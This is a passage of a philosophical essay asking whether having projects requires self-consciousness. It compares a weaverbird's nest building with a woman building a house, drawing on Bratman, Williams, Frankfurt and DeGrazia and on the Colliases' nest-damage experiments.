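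If Goodall was right about why Figan moved, this is better evidence than the Labrador at the door, because Figan had to allow for the effect of his own behaviour on Goliath. But it is a single observation, and Figan might simply have learned to keep away from Goliath when there was food about, and remembered the banana when Goliath got up.

Kaiser notes that DeGrazia criticises Singer for apparently treating self-consciousness as all-or-nothing. This matters because Singer's views on killing depend partly on which animals are self-conscious. If we took Figan's kind of planning as the standard, we might conclude that a dog had no self-awareness at all, when it only lacked the kind Figan showed.

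### Awareness of oneself without thoughts about oneself

Rowlands (2016), in *Are animals persons?*, argues that perceiving things already involves self-awareness. He calls self-awareness *reflective* if one's own body or mind is the object of a thought or perception. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror has reflective self-awareness, so reflective self-awareness requires less than reflective self-consciousness. *Pre-reflective* self-awareness is part of experiencing something other than oneself.

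He thinks we need the distinction because of cases like pain. The shopper who saw a man with an open rucksack on a security screen could wonder who the man was. But if the shopper had a headache, he could not wonder whose it was, because he would not first notice a pain and then work out that it was his.

Rowlands extends this to action. A man comes into a room for a long meeting and sees an empty chair. He may not notice its colour, though he would have if someone had sent him to fetch the red one. His goal affects what stands out to him even if he isn't thinking about the goal. The chair also looks like somewhere to sit only because his body is roughly the right size and shape, and it wouldn't look that way if he were twelve inches tall. Rowlands concludes that in seeing the chair this way, the man is aware of his goal and his body without thinking about either. Similarly, a strip of leaf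 might look to a weaverbird like something to thread.

However, an experience can depend on a part of one's body without making one aware of that part. The colours a woman sees depend on the pigments in her eyes, but she isn't aware of those pigments when she looks at a red door.

Rowlands has a test for pre-reflective self-awareness that might help. Suppose a dog finds another dog familiar. The first dog may be unable to think "I have seen this dog before", because he cannot think about himself. But if he could, finding the other dog familiar would guarantee that he was at least disposed to think this. A state passes the test if it is not about the creature that has it, but would guarantee that any creature capable of thoughts about itself was at least disposed to have one.

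It isn't clear that this test identifies something the dog already has. Anyone who knows French can read a story on a page of French, but a child who knows none doesn't understand the story in some simpler way by looking at the page. Likewise, if we ask what the dog would think if he had further abilities, we may learn more about those abilities than about his present experience.

Rowlands also appeals to the unity of a mind. Some philosophers hold that several thoughts belong to one creature because it has a further thought that they are all its own. Rowlands replies that we would then have to explain what makes the further thought belong with the rest. He thinks we can avoid this regress if self-awareness is already part of each experience. But he recognises that the thoughts may instead belong together because they occur in one brain or body, in which case their unity does not depend on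 any kind of self-awareness.

### The robot arm

A welding robot also keeps track of its own body. Suppose it has to weld a 500-millimetre seam. Its controller calculates the torch's position from the joint angles, records that the torch has covered 300 millimetres and has 200 to go, and switches off the arc at 500. If someone interrupts the job, the controller can resume it at the right place. So it has a record of what the arm has done and a specification of the completed task. Hardly anyone would say that the robot is aware of itself, any more than a phone is when it shows a driver's position on a map and updates the arrival time.

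If this is right, DeGrazia's argument leaves a gap between having a plan and having a sense of oneself. A plan can work without representing who will carry it out. A controller that runs only one arm doesn't need to record whose elbow is at 40 degrees, because it never receives readings from any other elbow. Similarly, people can say that it is four o'clock without thinking about their time zone, though they would have to consider it if they were phoning Tokyo. The Labrador may represent the knob, the door and the way out without representing herself, because there is never any doubt about which dog is going through.

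DeGrazia could reply that an animal has to distinguish itself from its surroundings to perceive them properly. When a weaverbird turns its head, the image of the nest sweeps across its eyes, and the bird must not mistake this for movement of the nest. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, connect the most basic bodily self-awareness with this ability to recognise sensations caused by one's own movements. But engineers can give a robot a similar ability by having its controller calculate how much force the arm's own motion should produce and treat any unexpected force as a sign that the arm has hit something.

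DeGrazia's argument faces a difficulty because "a sense of oneself" can mean two things. If it means only that a system uses information about its own state to guide what it does, then the argument applies to the Labrador, but it also implies that the robot is self-aware. If it means conscious awareness, we can exclude the robot, but we can no longer infer self-awareness from the successful pursuit of a goal. A weaverbird might keep track of its beak without being conscious of it, much as the robot's controller keeps track of a torch.

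Kaiser discusses a related objection based on the work of the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Baker agrees that a conscious animal perceives the world from where it is, but she calls this place just its "default location", and says the animal need not be aware of itself as being there. She reserves self-consciousness for beings that can think of themselves in the first person, which she believes requires language.

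### Consciousness, desire and a point of view

DeGrazia can answer that his argument is only about conscious animals. He explicitly sets aside artificial-intelligence systems, which he says may have linguistic abilities without consciousness or self-awareness. This deals with the robot, but it means his argument cannot show which things are conscious. Someone who doubts that birds have experiences will not change their mind on learning that birds build complicated nests.

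Once we assume consciousness, it is also less clear what action contributes to self-awareness. Kaiser draws on the phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of experience, and in particular on Dan Zahavi. Zahavi holds that every experience is *for* the one who has it, and that this is already a minimal kind of self-awareness. If so, a hungry weaverbird is self-aware even while it sits still on a branch. DeGrazia does not go this far, since he allows that a newborn baby might feel pain before it is aware of itself as a distinct being. The baby later discovers that touching its foot produces a feeling in both hand and foot, while grabbing a plastic block produces one only in the hand. So for him, learning what one can feel and control adds something to merely having experiences.

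Desire might also separate the animal from the robot. DeGrazia, in *Desires and beliefs*, connects wanting something with a disposition to "go for" it and with caring about it. The robot goes for the end of the seam but does not care whether it gets there, much as Hans Jonas said of the torpedo. An animal that cares about several things also has to choose between them. DeGrazia suggests that a snake might endure some pain to reach the only food nearby, instead of pulling back automatically. The snake differs from the robot in feeling the pain, not in weighing one thing against another, since a programmer could make a robot accept more heat in return for a faster weld.

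Like desire, a point of view helps the defender only if the animal is conscious. A robot measures positions from its own base, so some objects are to its left and some are out of its reach. In his reply to Baker, Kaiser says that an animal experiences things as being to the left or right *for itself*. This is more than having a position from which to measure, but only if there is something it is like to be the animal.

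Another strategy relies on behaviour that is harder to explain without self-awareness. Some birds bend material into hooks and use them as tools. Hegarty argues that a bird that works out how to do this for itself has to represent a situation that does not yet exist and combine it with its own goal. He thinks the best explanation is that the bird represents itself, though without a concept of itself. He compares this to the role that thinking of oneself *as* oneself plays in human action, as it did for the shopper with the open rucksack.

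Hegarty contrasts this with behaviour in which evolution or social learning, rather than the individual, has fitted the means to the goal. If weaverbirds inherit most of their technique, their nests are weak evidence of self-awareness by his standard. The birds could still count as self-aware on other grounds, since DeGrazia's case for self-awareness in birds does not depend on nest building.

### Whether the weaverbird is self-conscious

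Browning and Veit recommend asking in which ways, and how far, an animal is self-aware, rather than whether it is. They adopt a framework by Jonathan Birch and colleagues in which conscious experience varies along five dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of feelings such as pleasure and pain, the integration of experience over time, its unity at any one time, and selfhood. Browning and Veit propose that selfhood is also a matter of degree and may have several dimensions of its own. Its simplest forms involve telling internal sensations from external ones, while richer forms include recognising other subjects and being aware of their mental states.

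A weaverbird's self-awareness raises three separate questions: how well it distinguishes its own movements from movements around it, whether it expects to have needs it does not have now, and whether it can tell when it is unsure. The bird may do well on one and poorly on another, just as a marathon runner and a weightlifter can be fit in different ways without either being fitter overall. So Korsgaard could accept that the bird is aware of its body but deny that it can question its reasons, and DeGrazia would not have to disagree.

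Even the separate questions need careful wording. Browning and Veit describe DeGrazia's social self-awareness in terms of working out what others perceive, believe or want, but DeGrazia's own definition requires only awareness of one's position in social relationships. A male weaverbird might meet this definition by knowing which neighbour usually drives him off, without knowing what that neighbour is thinking.

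This approach does not settle what purposes require. A philosopher who says they require self-awareness still has to say which kind and how much. Browning and Veit treat selfhood as a dimension of consciousness, so if the robot is not conscious, it has no place on the scale, not even at the bottom.

They also reject any quick inference from goals to self-awareness. They hold that all living systems act towards goals in some sense, but "need not be aware of their goals". They distinguish this from a richer kind of agency, in which an individual flexibly and intentionally sets goals to promote its own preferred ends. So when a weaverbird threads a strip accurately, we may have some evidence that it registers where its beak is, but very little evidence about whether it expects to have a finished nest.

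## What a project is and whether it needs self-consciousness

A weaverbird could expect a finished nest and still have no project, just as a dog that hears a tin opening expects its supper but has no project. The woman building her house has expectations too, but she has also decided to bring something about over several years, has arranged other parts of her life around it, and could call it off.

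### Goals and plans

Bratman (1987), a philosopher of action, treats an intention as an element of a partial plan, and not just as a want strong enough to produce action. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he writes that "[n]ot all goal-directed agents are planning agents". He gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. Once he has decided to go, he has to get a plane ticket and can stop considering tickets to Paris. He doesn't yet have to decide how to get from the airport to her house, because he trusts himself to settle that in time. Most human plans are partial in this way. People can't work out every detail in advance, and it often makes little sense to try, since they will know more later.

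Plans have to meet requirements that wants do not. The builder can reasonably want to spend August in Portugal and also want to spend it putting the roof on, but she makes a mistake if she plans to do both. She also makes a mistake if she plans to have a roof by winter but never looks for a roofer, or if she reconsiders whether to build every time she passes a nice flat. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's book of that name, explains that for Bratman a handful of such requirements are part of what it is to be a plan. So someone who says she plans to build a house but feels no pressure to meet any of them is probably only daydreaming.

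Plans also contain smaller plans. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, imagines someone who keeps a plan to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. Similarly, when the builder runs short of money and drops the upper floor, she changes a sub-plan but continues the same project of building the house.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and turns a person's reasoning from ends to means. The criticism draws on reinforcement learning, an approach in cognitive science in which agents make choices and learn from the outcomes. Projects do often develop this way. In her second summer, the builder might discover that she enjoys laying bricks more than she looks forward to living in the house, and start to wonder about building for other people. But she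 would learn this only because she had kept to the plan for two summers, and throughout that time the plan was the reason she ordered bricks and ignored flats.

### Projects as reasons to go on living

People often use the word "project" for something weightier than a trivial plan. The English philosopher Bernard Williams described this weightier kind in papers that Gorman interprets in detail in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*. Williams distinguished conditional desires, which assume that one will be alive, from categorical desires. For example, a man's desire to eat whenever he is hungry doesn't give him a reason to stay alive, since he won't be hungry if he is dead.

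A *categorical desire* does not depend on the assumption that one will be alive. Williams imagined someone rationally considering suicide because of some evil that lies ahead. If he decides to go on living, some desire has led him to do so. That desire can't depend on the assumption that he will be alive, because it settles whether he will be. Wanting to care for one's child could do this, or wanting to travel the world. One of the papers takes its title from an opera by Janáček about a singer who has taken an elixir that lets her live for 300 years. She presumably still likes to be warm and fed, but she has nothing left to live *for*, and she refuses another dose.

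Williams called some categorical desires *ground projects*. According to *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is closely tied to a person's existence, gives meaning to his life and propels him into the future, and it may conflict radically with morality. It need not be selfish. Williams thought people usually have a cluster of such projects, and that their lives would lose meaning only if they lost all or most of them.

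The American philosopher John Rawls considered something broader still, the plan of a whole life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that a person's good depends on the plan she would choose after careful deliberation, and that happiness consists in carrying out such a plan successfully. He imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that if this really is the man's nature, a plan centred on counting grass determines his good. Pawlett Howell objects that a person's good can't consist in a life plan, because anyone planning a life already works from what she takes to be good. This seems right about the builder, who didn't learn from a plan that she would like the morning sun.

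Someone learning Portuguese has a project even if she has no plan for her life as a whole and would not call the language a reason to live. So if having a project requires self-consciousness, it must be because of something that even ordinary projects like this one involve.

### What having a project requires

Four things seem true of anyone with a project: the goal lies in her future, she relies on herself to continue the work, she has adopted the goal, and she can abandon it. Some of these require more self-awareness than others.

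An activity can go on for a long time without being directed at anything far off. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, describes a pigeon pecking seeds. An observer can truly say that it has been foraging all morning, and the food will benefit it for some time after it stops, but the pigeon may be concerned only with the seeds in front of it. Someone with a project must have some idea of later times, but those times need not fall within her own life. Ferrero also imagines agents who exist only for a moment but can foresee and care about what will happen long afterwards. People who plant walnut trees at the age of eighty come close to this. Aiming at something in the future therefore takes no more than minimal self-awareness, although the person's own part of the work must lie in her own future.

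Ferrero's momentary agents have to hope that others will carry on their plans, whereas the builder relies mainly on herself. Bratman argues that this kind of reliance is part of intending. Suppose he decides in the afternoon how to answer certain questions at an interview that evening. His intention depends on his expecting to still have it that evening if things go as he foresees. He expects to remember his decision, fill in the details and act on it. That takes temporal self-awareness, because he has to think of the person at the interview as himself.

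Bratman adds that much of this can be implicit, which makes it harder to say who has such expectations. A welding controller that can resume an interrupted seam might seem to expect a future for itself too. One test is whether present behaviour depends on the expectation. If the builder learns in March that she must move abroad in June, she will stop ordering timber or look for someone to take over. An ordinary welding robot does not change how it welds when its owner is about to scrap it.

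Taking up an end is harder to define. Harry Frankfurt, who compared the two spiders, proposed in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that persons care which of their desires moves them to act. He described a drug addict who hates his craving and wants a different desire to move him. Frankfurt called this want a *second-order volition*. He used the term *wanton* for a second addict, who is just as dependent but does not care which desire moves him. *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) reports that Frankfurt counted all non-human animals, all human infants and some human adults as wantons.

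Taking up an end requires reflective self-consciousness if it means wanting one's desire for that end to be effective. But Frankfurt allowed that a wanton can reason about how to get what he wants. A clever wanton whose desire for a house stayed strong might spend three years building one and order the timber in good time. It would be hard to deny that he had something like a project. The American philosopher Gary Watson also objected that people who deliberate usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. The builder who wondered whether to build on the meadow, for example, was thinking mostly about the meadow rather than her own desires.

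We can instead understand taking up an end as settling what one will do and then treating it as settled. This requires awareness of oneself over time but no thoughts about one's desires. It may not even require a moment of decision. A farmer's daughter may drift into running the farm and realise at forty that it has become her life's work. Williams thought that if the question of whether someone's life has a point doesn't arise, that is a good sign that it does have one.

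Giving up a project is different from just stopping. The pigeon stops when the seeds run out, and a man who forgets about the half-built canoe in his garage has stopped building it, but neither has given up a project. To do that, someone has to know that she has the project and decide not to go on. She may hardly think about herself when she decides, like the man deciding whether to wrap his garden tap. She might, for instance, give up building a house because the meadow she chose turns out to be a bog. Often, though, people give up projects they could still complete, because finishing them would take too much away from something else they care about. A builder who sells her plot so that she can use the money and the years for her grandchildren has compared two of her own aims, and in doing so she has exercised reflective self-consciousness.

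Being able to drop a project also makes it possible to stick to one. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay and then changes his mind. Each choice expresses something he values, and he doesn't think the two values can be compared. Bratman argues that by switching, the young man governs his life over time less well than if he had stuck to his first decision. This criticism couldn't apply to a creature that was unable to reconsider, because its carrying on wouldn't count as sticking to a decision.

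Any project, then, requires temporal self-awareness. Weighing a project against one's other aims also requires reflective self-consciousness. A creature with only temporal self-awareness could plan, and could stop when it found the way blocked, but it could not ask whether its plan was still worth carrying out. It would have something between a mere goal and a project like the builder's. If a project must be something one can give up because it no longer seems worth doing, such a creature has no projects in the full sense.

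### A nest and a house

Suppose a male weaverbird has fastened some strips to a palm frond by the first evening, has a chamber by the third and a tunnel by the fifth. Each day's work builds on the day before, but he need not have thought yesterday about what he would do today. When he comes back in the morning, most of what he needs to continue is in front of him, and he can see from the half-made wall where another strip can go. Ferrero argues that agents concerned only with the present can produce long and well-structured activities in this way, each step preparing for the next. He conjectures that most non-human organisms, and perhaps all of them, are agents of this kind. Their activities often have this structure because natural selection has favoured it, but the organisms themselves need no idea of it.

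From the road, the woman building her house might for a while look much like the bird building its nest. She, too, can see where yesterday's work ended. But in February, before there are any walls, she orders windows for openings that will not exist until July, though nothing on the site prompts her to. She turns down a job in another city that would start in the autumn. She hasn't chosen the kitchen tiles, but she isn't worried because she knows she will. When the merchant raises the price of timber, she takes the difference out of the budget for the upper floor. She could not plan the work this way without thinking about the future, whereas the bird could build exactly as it does without any thought of next week.

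How long the work takes does not explain the difference. A man can plan and build a shed in a weekend, while generations of beavers may maintain a dam for decades without any of them planning it. A weaverbird would be more like the man if, with nothing in front of him to prompt it, he did something that was of no use until days later, such as putting aside strips for a tunnel he had not begun. Experimenters have looked for similar behaviour in jays and ravens, using food and tools. This would be some sign of planning, but it would not show that the weaverbird could ask himself whether the nest was worth the trouble.

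### Strawson, absorbed work and Regan

The British philosopher Galen Strawson reports in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that he has no sense of his life as a story. He calls people like himself *episodic*. He knows that he is a human being with a past and a future, but when he thinks of himself as an inner self, he does not feel that this self existed in the more distant past or will exist in the more distant future. Yet he has written several long books, each of which was clearly a project.

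Strawson's report is good evidence that a person can have projects without living out a story. It is weaker evidence that a person can have them without temporal self-awareness, because to write a book he still has to know at least that he is the one who will be at the desk on Monday. Bratman also doubts that a story is the basic tie between a person's past and future efforts. He compares one person's efforts at different times to those of two people acting together. When two friends paint a house, each fits what she does to the other's part. Similarly, someone painting alone over two days leaves the window frames for Sunday, and on Sunday she fits her work to what she did on Saturday. Bratman means this as a metaphor, and he points out that the parallel is only partial, because what she does on Sunday can't affect what she did on Saturday.

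People absorbed in their work raise a different worry. A potter may spend most of her working day like the cook with her sauce, or like the runner in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* who feels only dismay at the thought of missing a bus. But she becomes aware of herself and her plans when the kiln breaks and she has to decide whether to repair it or put off the exhibition. The case is harder for a man who has tended the same roses for fifty years and never wondered whether to go on. His ability to wonder may be enough to make the garden his project. If illness took away this ability and he still pruned every spring out of habit, we would hesitate to call the garden his project any longer, even if the roses did as well as ever.

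Tom Regan challenged the importance of projects in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), arguing that many animals have *preference autonomy*, meaning that they have preferences and can act to satisfy them. Kant thought autonomy requires being able to examine one's reasons, but Regan thought it doesn't always. A dog that moves to the cool side of the house on a hot afternoon is doing what it prefers, and its life can go well or badly. If Regan is right, a creature can have a life of its own without having projects. This is a reason not to overrate projects, but it doesn't show that dogs have any. Hurley calls the particular settings in which an animal can act on its own reasons "islands of practical rationality". The builder's project isn't limited to one such setting, because the builder has to weigh it against the job offer, the flat and the grandchildren.

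### Projects and the wrongness of killing

Some philosophers have tied the right to life, or the badness of death, to abilities like those involved in having projects. The American philosopher Michael Tooley argued in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self as a continuing subject of experiences, and believes that it is one. *Self-consciousness and moral status*, an essay on this argument, explains that for Tooley, having a right to something means, roughly, that you can want it and that others ought not to take it away if you do. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences, and nobody can want that without some idea of being such a subject. On this view, newborn babies and most animals have no right to life.

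In reply, the essay argues that rights don't depend on wants in this way. A stubborn four-year-old who doesn't want to go to school still has a right to an education. Tooley made exceptions for people who are temporarily unconscious, emotionally unbalanced or conditioned not to want something, and eventually required only the capacity to want to go on living. But being able to want something doesn't generally give someone a right to it. For example, a man who could want a weekend in Oslo, but doesn't, has no right to have others keep the trip possible for him.

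Chappell (2011), in *On the very idea of criteria for personhood*, points out that if persons must believe that they are continuing selves, then David Hume, Derek Parfit and most Buddhists are not persons. Chappell's main objection is that parents treat their children as persons before the children are self-conscious, rather than testing them for self-consciousness first. For example, a toddler puts a book on his sister's lap, and his mother says how kind he is to share it. There may have been no fact about what he was doing until then, but he learns from her reaction to see it as giving.

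Children may acquire their first projects when other people suggest them. For example, a boy who has piled up six boxes may start building a castle because someone asks whether that is what he is doing. However, this works only with a creature that can take up the suggestion. A weaverbird would not acquire a project however often someone asked about its nest. Chappell's account therefore explains how human beings develop such abilities, and why we should not wait for evidence of them before treating a child as a person. It does not establish how much an animal's life matters.

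Peter Singer argues that a preference utilitarian, who judges actions by how far they satisfy preferences, will normally think it worse to kill a person than another kind of being, because a person's most important preferences tend to be about the future. A fish struggling on a hook shows that it wants the pain or fear to stop, but Singer thinks this is no evidence that it prefers to go on existing. *Self-consciousness and moral status* replies that people may look ahead less as they grow old, yet killing them does not become less wrong. It adds that a man's irrational plans for events 200 years from now do not make it worse to kill him.

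The essay also argues that wants about the future need not be about oneself, citing a strong interest in a certain child's success and a salmon's interest in getting all the way up the stream. The salmon is the less convincing example, because it may only be swimming against the current, and if "interest" just means that arriving would be good for it, the fish need not want anything. The child is a better example, but it brings back the question of who will do the work. A man's hope that his neighbour's daughter will do well can be fulfilled even if he dies, but if he has promised to teach her the violin, he must be alive to do it. Wants about the future give a person a stake in surviving mainly when he has to bring something about himself, as he does in a project.

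Ruth Cigman applied Williams's distinction to animals in *Death, Misfortune and Species Inequality* (1981). She argued that death is a misfortune only for a creature with categorical desires, and that animals lack them because they don't understand life and death well enough to value being alive. This seems to require more than Williams's definition does. A bird bringing food to its chicks does not appear to want them fed only if it will be alive itself. Cigman could answer that Williams introduced categorical desires through a person deciding whether to live, which no bird does. Gorman mentions reasons to doubt that Williams's two categories exclude each other, so the bird's desire may not fit neatly into either.

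Regan replied that death harms an animal by depriving it of the good things it would otherwise have had, whether or not it ever thought about them, so his argument doesn't depend on classifying desires. This is hard to deny for a one-year-old child, who understands death no better than a cat does but for whom dying is surely a misfortune. Even so, projects can make death worse in another way. Death deprives both the cat and the builder of future pleasures, but it also leaves the builder's house without a roof after three years of work.

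### Autonomy without feeling

These arguments all connect the wrongness of killing with what a creature wants or what is good for it. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, asks whether the ability to govern one's own life could matter by itself. He imagines an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She can reflect on what to do, and she judges reasonably well what is worth doing and what the world is like. Nobody has manipulated her into values she can't shed. Mogensen thinks these conditions are enough to make her autonomous, though he doesn't claim they are necessary.

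Nothing in this description implies that Artemis has feelings. Mogensen argues that a being without emotions, moods, pleasure or pain can't be benefited or harmed, because what is good for someone must stir some feeling in her. Jonas would probably have concluded that nothing is at stake for Artemis. Mogensen thinks we can still wrong her, since people have duties to each other that aren't about welfare. For instance, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do her good.

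He supports this with a case from the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines *Vulcans*, conscious beings with intellectual and moral goals but no feelings. It seems monstrous to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a huckleberry, and Mogensen thinks their autonomy best explains why. But he doesn't think they have every claim on us that people have. A person who needs money for food or medicine has some claim on our help, while someone who wants money to give to his church does not, even if he cares more about the church than about eating. Artemis's projects would be like the gift to the church. We ought not to interfere with them, but we would have less reason to help.

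Vulcans are conscious, so they don't show whether a being without experience could have moral standing. Mogensen is more tentative about that question. He describes Artemis's abilities without mentioning consciousness. He worries that saying autonomy matters morally only in conscious beings resembles prejudice, since interfering with one group's self-government would count as wrong while the same interference with another group's wouldn't matter at all.

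Alternatively, autonomy may bring consciousness with it. On one theory, a state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialised systems at once. An agent that governs itself may need to bring its information together in this way. On another theory, a state is conscious when the creature is aware of being in it, and people need something like that awareness to step back from a desire. Mogensen takes both suggestions seriously but notes that self-government may require a different kind of awareness from the kind that produces experience.

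Mogensen finds it more promising to argue from what it takes to have good reasons for a belief. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when prompted to guess they can reliably tell whether an object is there. Such a patient does not seem justified in believing that it is there. If perception justifies beliefs only through conscious experience, a being without experience could hardly be rational about its surroundings, and so could hardly be autonomous in his sense. Philosophers who think that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief may reject this. Mogensen answers that they may be explaining what makes a belief justified, whereas autonomy depends on whether the *person* is justified in holding it.

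## What nest-building birds aim at

A weaverbird can have purposes without having a project. It may be aiming at a finished nest, or it may only be making movements that produce one when the twigs and grass are suitable, and an onlooker couldn't tell which. Marx denied that a bee pictures its comb before building it, but he offered no experiments. Biologists have since run experiments in which they damaged nests, changed the building material and controlled what young birds experienced before they first built.

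### Two models of nest building

On the *chain* model, each finished step cues the next. A ring of grass prompts the bird to start a chamber, and a closed chamber prompts it to start an entrance, so the bird never needs to register what the steps lead to. *The acheulean handaxe*, a paper comparing stone tools with what birds make, describes the long-tailed tit's nest in this way. The tit uses a few stereotyped actions to make a ball out of thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spiderweb. According to the paper, this takes construction rules and some local insight, but not necessarily a mental image of the finished nest.

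In the *goal-representation* model, the bird compares its work with an inner representation of the finished nest, or of a finished part of it. It changes whatever differs and stops when the two match.

| What happens | If the chain model is right | If the goal-representation model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone damages the nest | The bird resumes at whatever step the damaged nest now prompts, even if the result is abnormal | The bird restores the normal form, by an unusual route if necessary |
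| Someone changes the material | The bird makes its usual movements, and the nest comes out different | The bird changes its movements or its choices to get the same nest |
| The bird gains experience | It carries out each step more skilfully | It also gets better at choosing whatever brings the finished nest closer |

Some results fit both models. If an experimenter cuts the chamber off a nest, a ring remains, and a ring is the cue for building a chamber, so on either model we should expect the bird to rebuild it. Evidence about learning doesn't decide between the models either, since practice can improve the steps of a chain and a bird might inherit its representation of a nest. The most informative experiments are ones where following the cue would take the bird further from a normal nest.

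### The Colliases' weaverbirds

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Nicholas and Elsie Collias studied village weavers in a large outdoor aviary in Los Angeles, where 11 or 12 males wove more than 250 nests in three years. *An Experimental Study of the Mechanisms of Nest Building in a Weaverbird* (1962) describes how a male tears off some 300 strips of leaf, one at a time. He fastens the first ones to a twig and extends them into a ring. He stands on the bottom of the ring for most of the remaining work, weaving the egg chamber in front of him and leaning over backwards to build the antechamber and entrance behind him. He thatches a ceiling of short, broad strips under the roof. If a female accepts the nest, he usually adds a short tube to the entrance.

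The Colliases cut away different parts of the nest, repeating each kind of damage on at least five fresh nests. The males rebuilt whatever was missing, except the bottom of the ring. When that was gone, the sides spread apart under the bird's feet and he usually abandoned the nest. These repairs rule out the possibility that a male runs through an internal series of stages regardless of the state of the nest, because such a male would not build a second egg chamber after finishing the first. But they don't show whether he follows a chain of cues from the nest or a representation of the goal.

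The entrance tube provided a better test. A male normally stops when he has tucked in the loose ends around the rim, which leaves a tube 5 to 10 centimetres long. The Colliases threaded one end of a new strip into the rim and left the rest hanging. The male wove it in, although he could have pulled it out and dropped it. By repeating this, they got one male to build a tube 30 centimetres long. He seems to have been responding to loose ends, since he should have stopped much earlier if he had been comparing the tube with a representation of a normal one.

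Short strips also led to abnormal nests. When the Colliases supplied only strips 12 to 15 centimetres long, just one male closed the bottom of his ring, and he succeeded because the twigs on either side happened to converge there. The others kept thickening the top and sides of rings that had no bottom. There is no sign that they changed their method to suit the material, though they may not have been able to do anything else.

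Other experiments are harder to interpret. When the Colliases tipped a nest back so that its entrance no longer faced the ground, the male added an abnormal hood that made it face the ground again. He could have been responding to a cue, but a bird that aims at a downward-facing entrance would do the same. In another nest, a palm stem blocked the light at the back of the egg chamber, and the male left a large hole in the wall there. The Colliases concluded that a male stops work on the chamber when he can no longer see daylight through it. However, he may have left the hole because the nest didn't need a wall there, just as a person who builds a shed against a garden wall leaves out the fourth side.

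The Colliases favoured the chain model, concluding that each stage of the nest largely provides the stimuli for ending that stage and starting the next. They also wove a passable nest themselves by copying the males' techniques. This is good evidence that the techniques are enough to produce a nest, although the Colliases knew what they were trying to make and the birds may not.

One of their observations does not fit a simple chain. When a male begins the ceiling, he stops collecting long, narrow strips and looks for short, broad ones. He has to choose them where the leaves grow, away from the nest. The Colliases inferred that he carries "a picture or 'set' in his brain" of the best material for the current stage. That picture would represent a goal, but the goal would be a strip rather than a nest.

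Males were also flexible in placing single strips, often trying another spot when a strip did not hold. The male keeps the same end, fastening the strip, but changes the means. This resembles the behaviour Susan Hurley looks for in deciding whether an animal has reasons. So he seems to pursue goals that take seconds to achieve, even if building the whole nest is not one of them.

### Two wasps

The same kind of experiment on an insect gave an even clearer result. The Australian mud wasp *Paralastor* builds a curved mud funnel over the entrance to its nest. Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, found that the wasp builds in distinct stages, each with its own behaviour and trigger, and that finishing one stage triggers the next. When Smith made a hole in the top of a finished funnel, the wasp built a second funnel over the hole.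 A dab of mud would have closed it, but the wasp responded as it normally does to a hole in the mud, by building a funnel.

The digger wasp is much more famous, but the evidence about it is weaker. A female brings a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she inspects the inside, then comes out and drags it in. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular story, she will repeat this for as long as somebody keeps moving the cricket, which supposedly proves that she is an automaton.

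Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and the story's fame to Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter. He argues that the story's message is much clearer than the results behind it, and the latest empirical study he found dates from 1985. Fabre got one wasp to repeat her inspection about forty times, but he also reported that wasps from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

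Even endless repetition would not by itself show that behaviour lacks a purpose. A man who always checks the gas before leaving the house will check it twice if he comes back for his umbrella. His routine depends on a cue, but he still has a purpose in following it. Smith's experiment is stronger evidence for a chain of responses because the wasp's response to the cue produced a structure that no intact nest has.

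### What practice changes

In *The Development of Nest-Building Behavior in a Weaverbird* (1964), Collias and Collias also tested how much of weaving a male has to learn. They compared males reared by their parents in the aviary with males hand-reared without nest material. At almost a year old, three males from each group received palm strips or reed grass. In the first week the deprived males did not weave a stitch. When formal counts began in the third week, they wove 26 per cent of the strips they carried, against 62 per cent for the parent-reared males.

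After about three months with a constant supply of grass, the figures were 52 and 77 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only three birds in each group, it would have had to be very large to reach significance. During those months, two of the deprived males wove one nest each, while the three experienced males wove 11 in total. The Colliases saw no obvious difference in quality between the two groups' nests.

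The deprived males mainly lacked the ability to put their movements together. They could already choose a suitable strip, hold it down with a foot and poke the end into the mesh of the cage. But they let go too early, or pulled the strip out before it was secure. One young male made 36 stitches in five daily one-hour sessions and undid them all. The Colliases called this the "Penelope act", after the wife of Odysseus, who unpicked her weaving every night.

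Another male grew up without seeing any other weaverbird. The Colliases took him from the nest before his eyes opened and gave him raffia and other material from an early age. He made his first stitch at five and a half months, a ring at eleven months and a nest at a year. They saw no difference between his later nests and those of other males his age.

This male cannot have been copying nests he had seen. If he had a representation of a finished nest, he must have inherited it or formed it from his own attempts. The chain model explains his success more simply, because he would have needed only the right tendencies and enough practice for one to lead to the next. But he was a single bird, and the simplicity of an explanation is not strong evidence about what has evolved in a brain.

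### Whether a weaver repeats himself

A different approach is to compare several nests by the same male. Biologists measure how consistent individuals are with a number called repeatability:

repeatability = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

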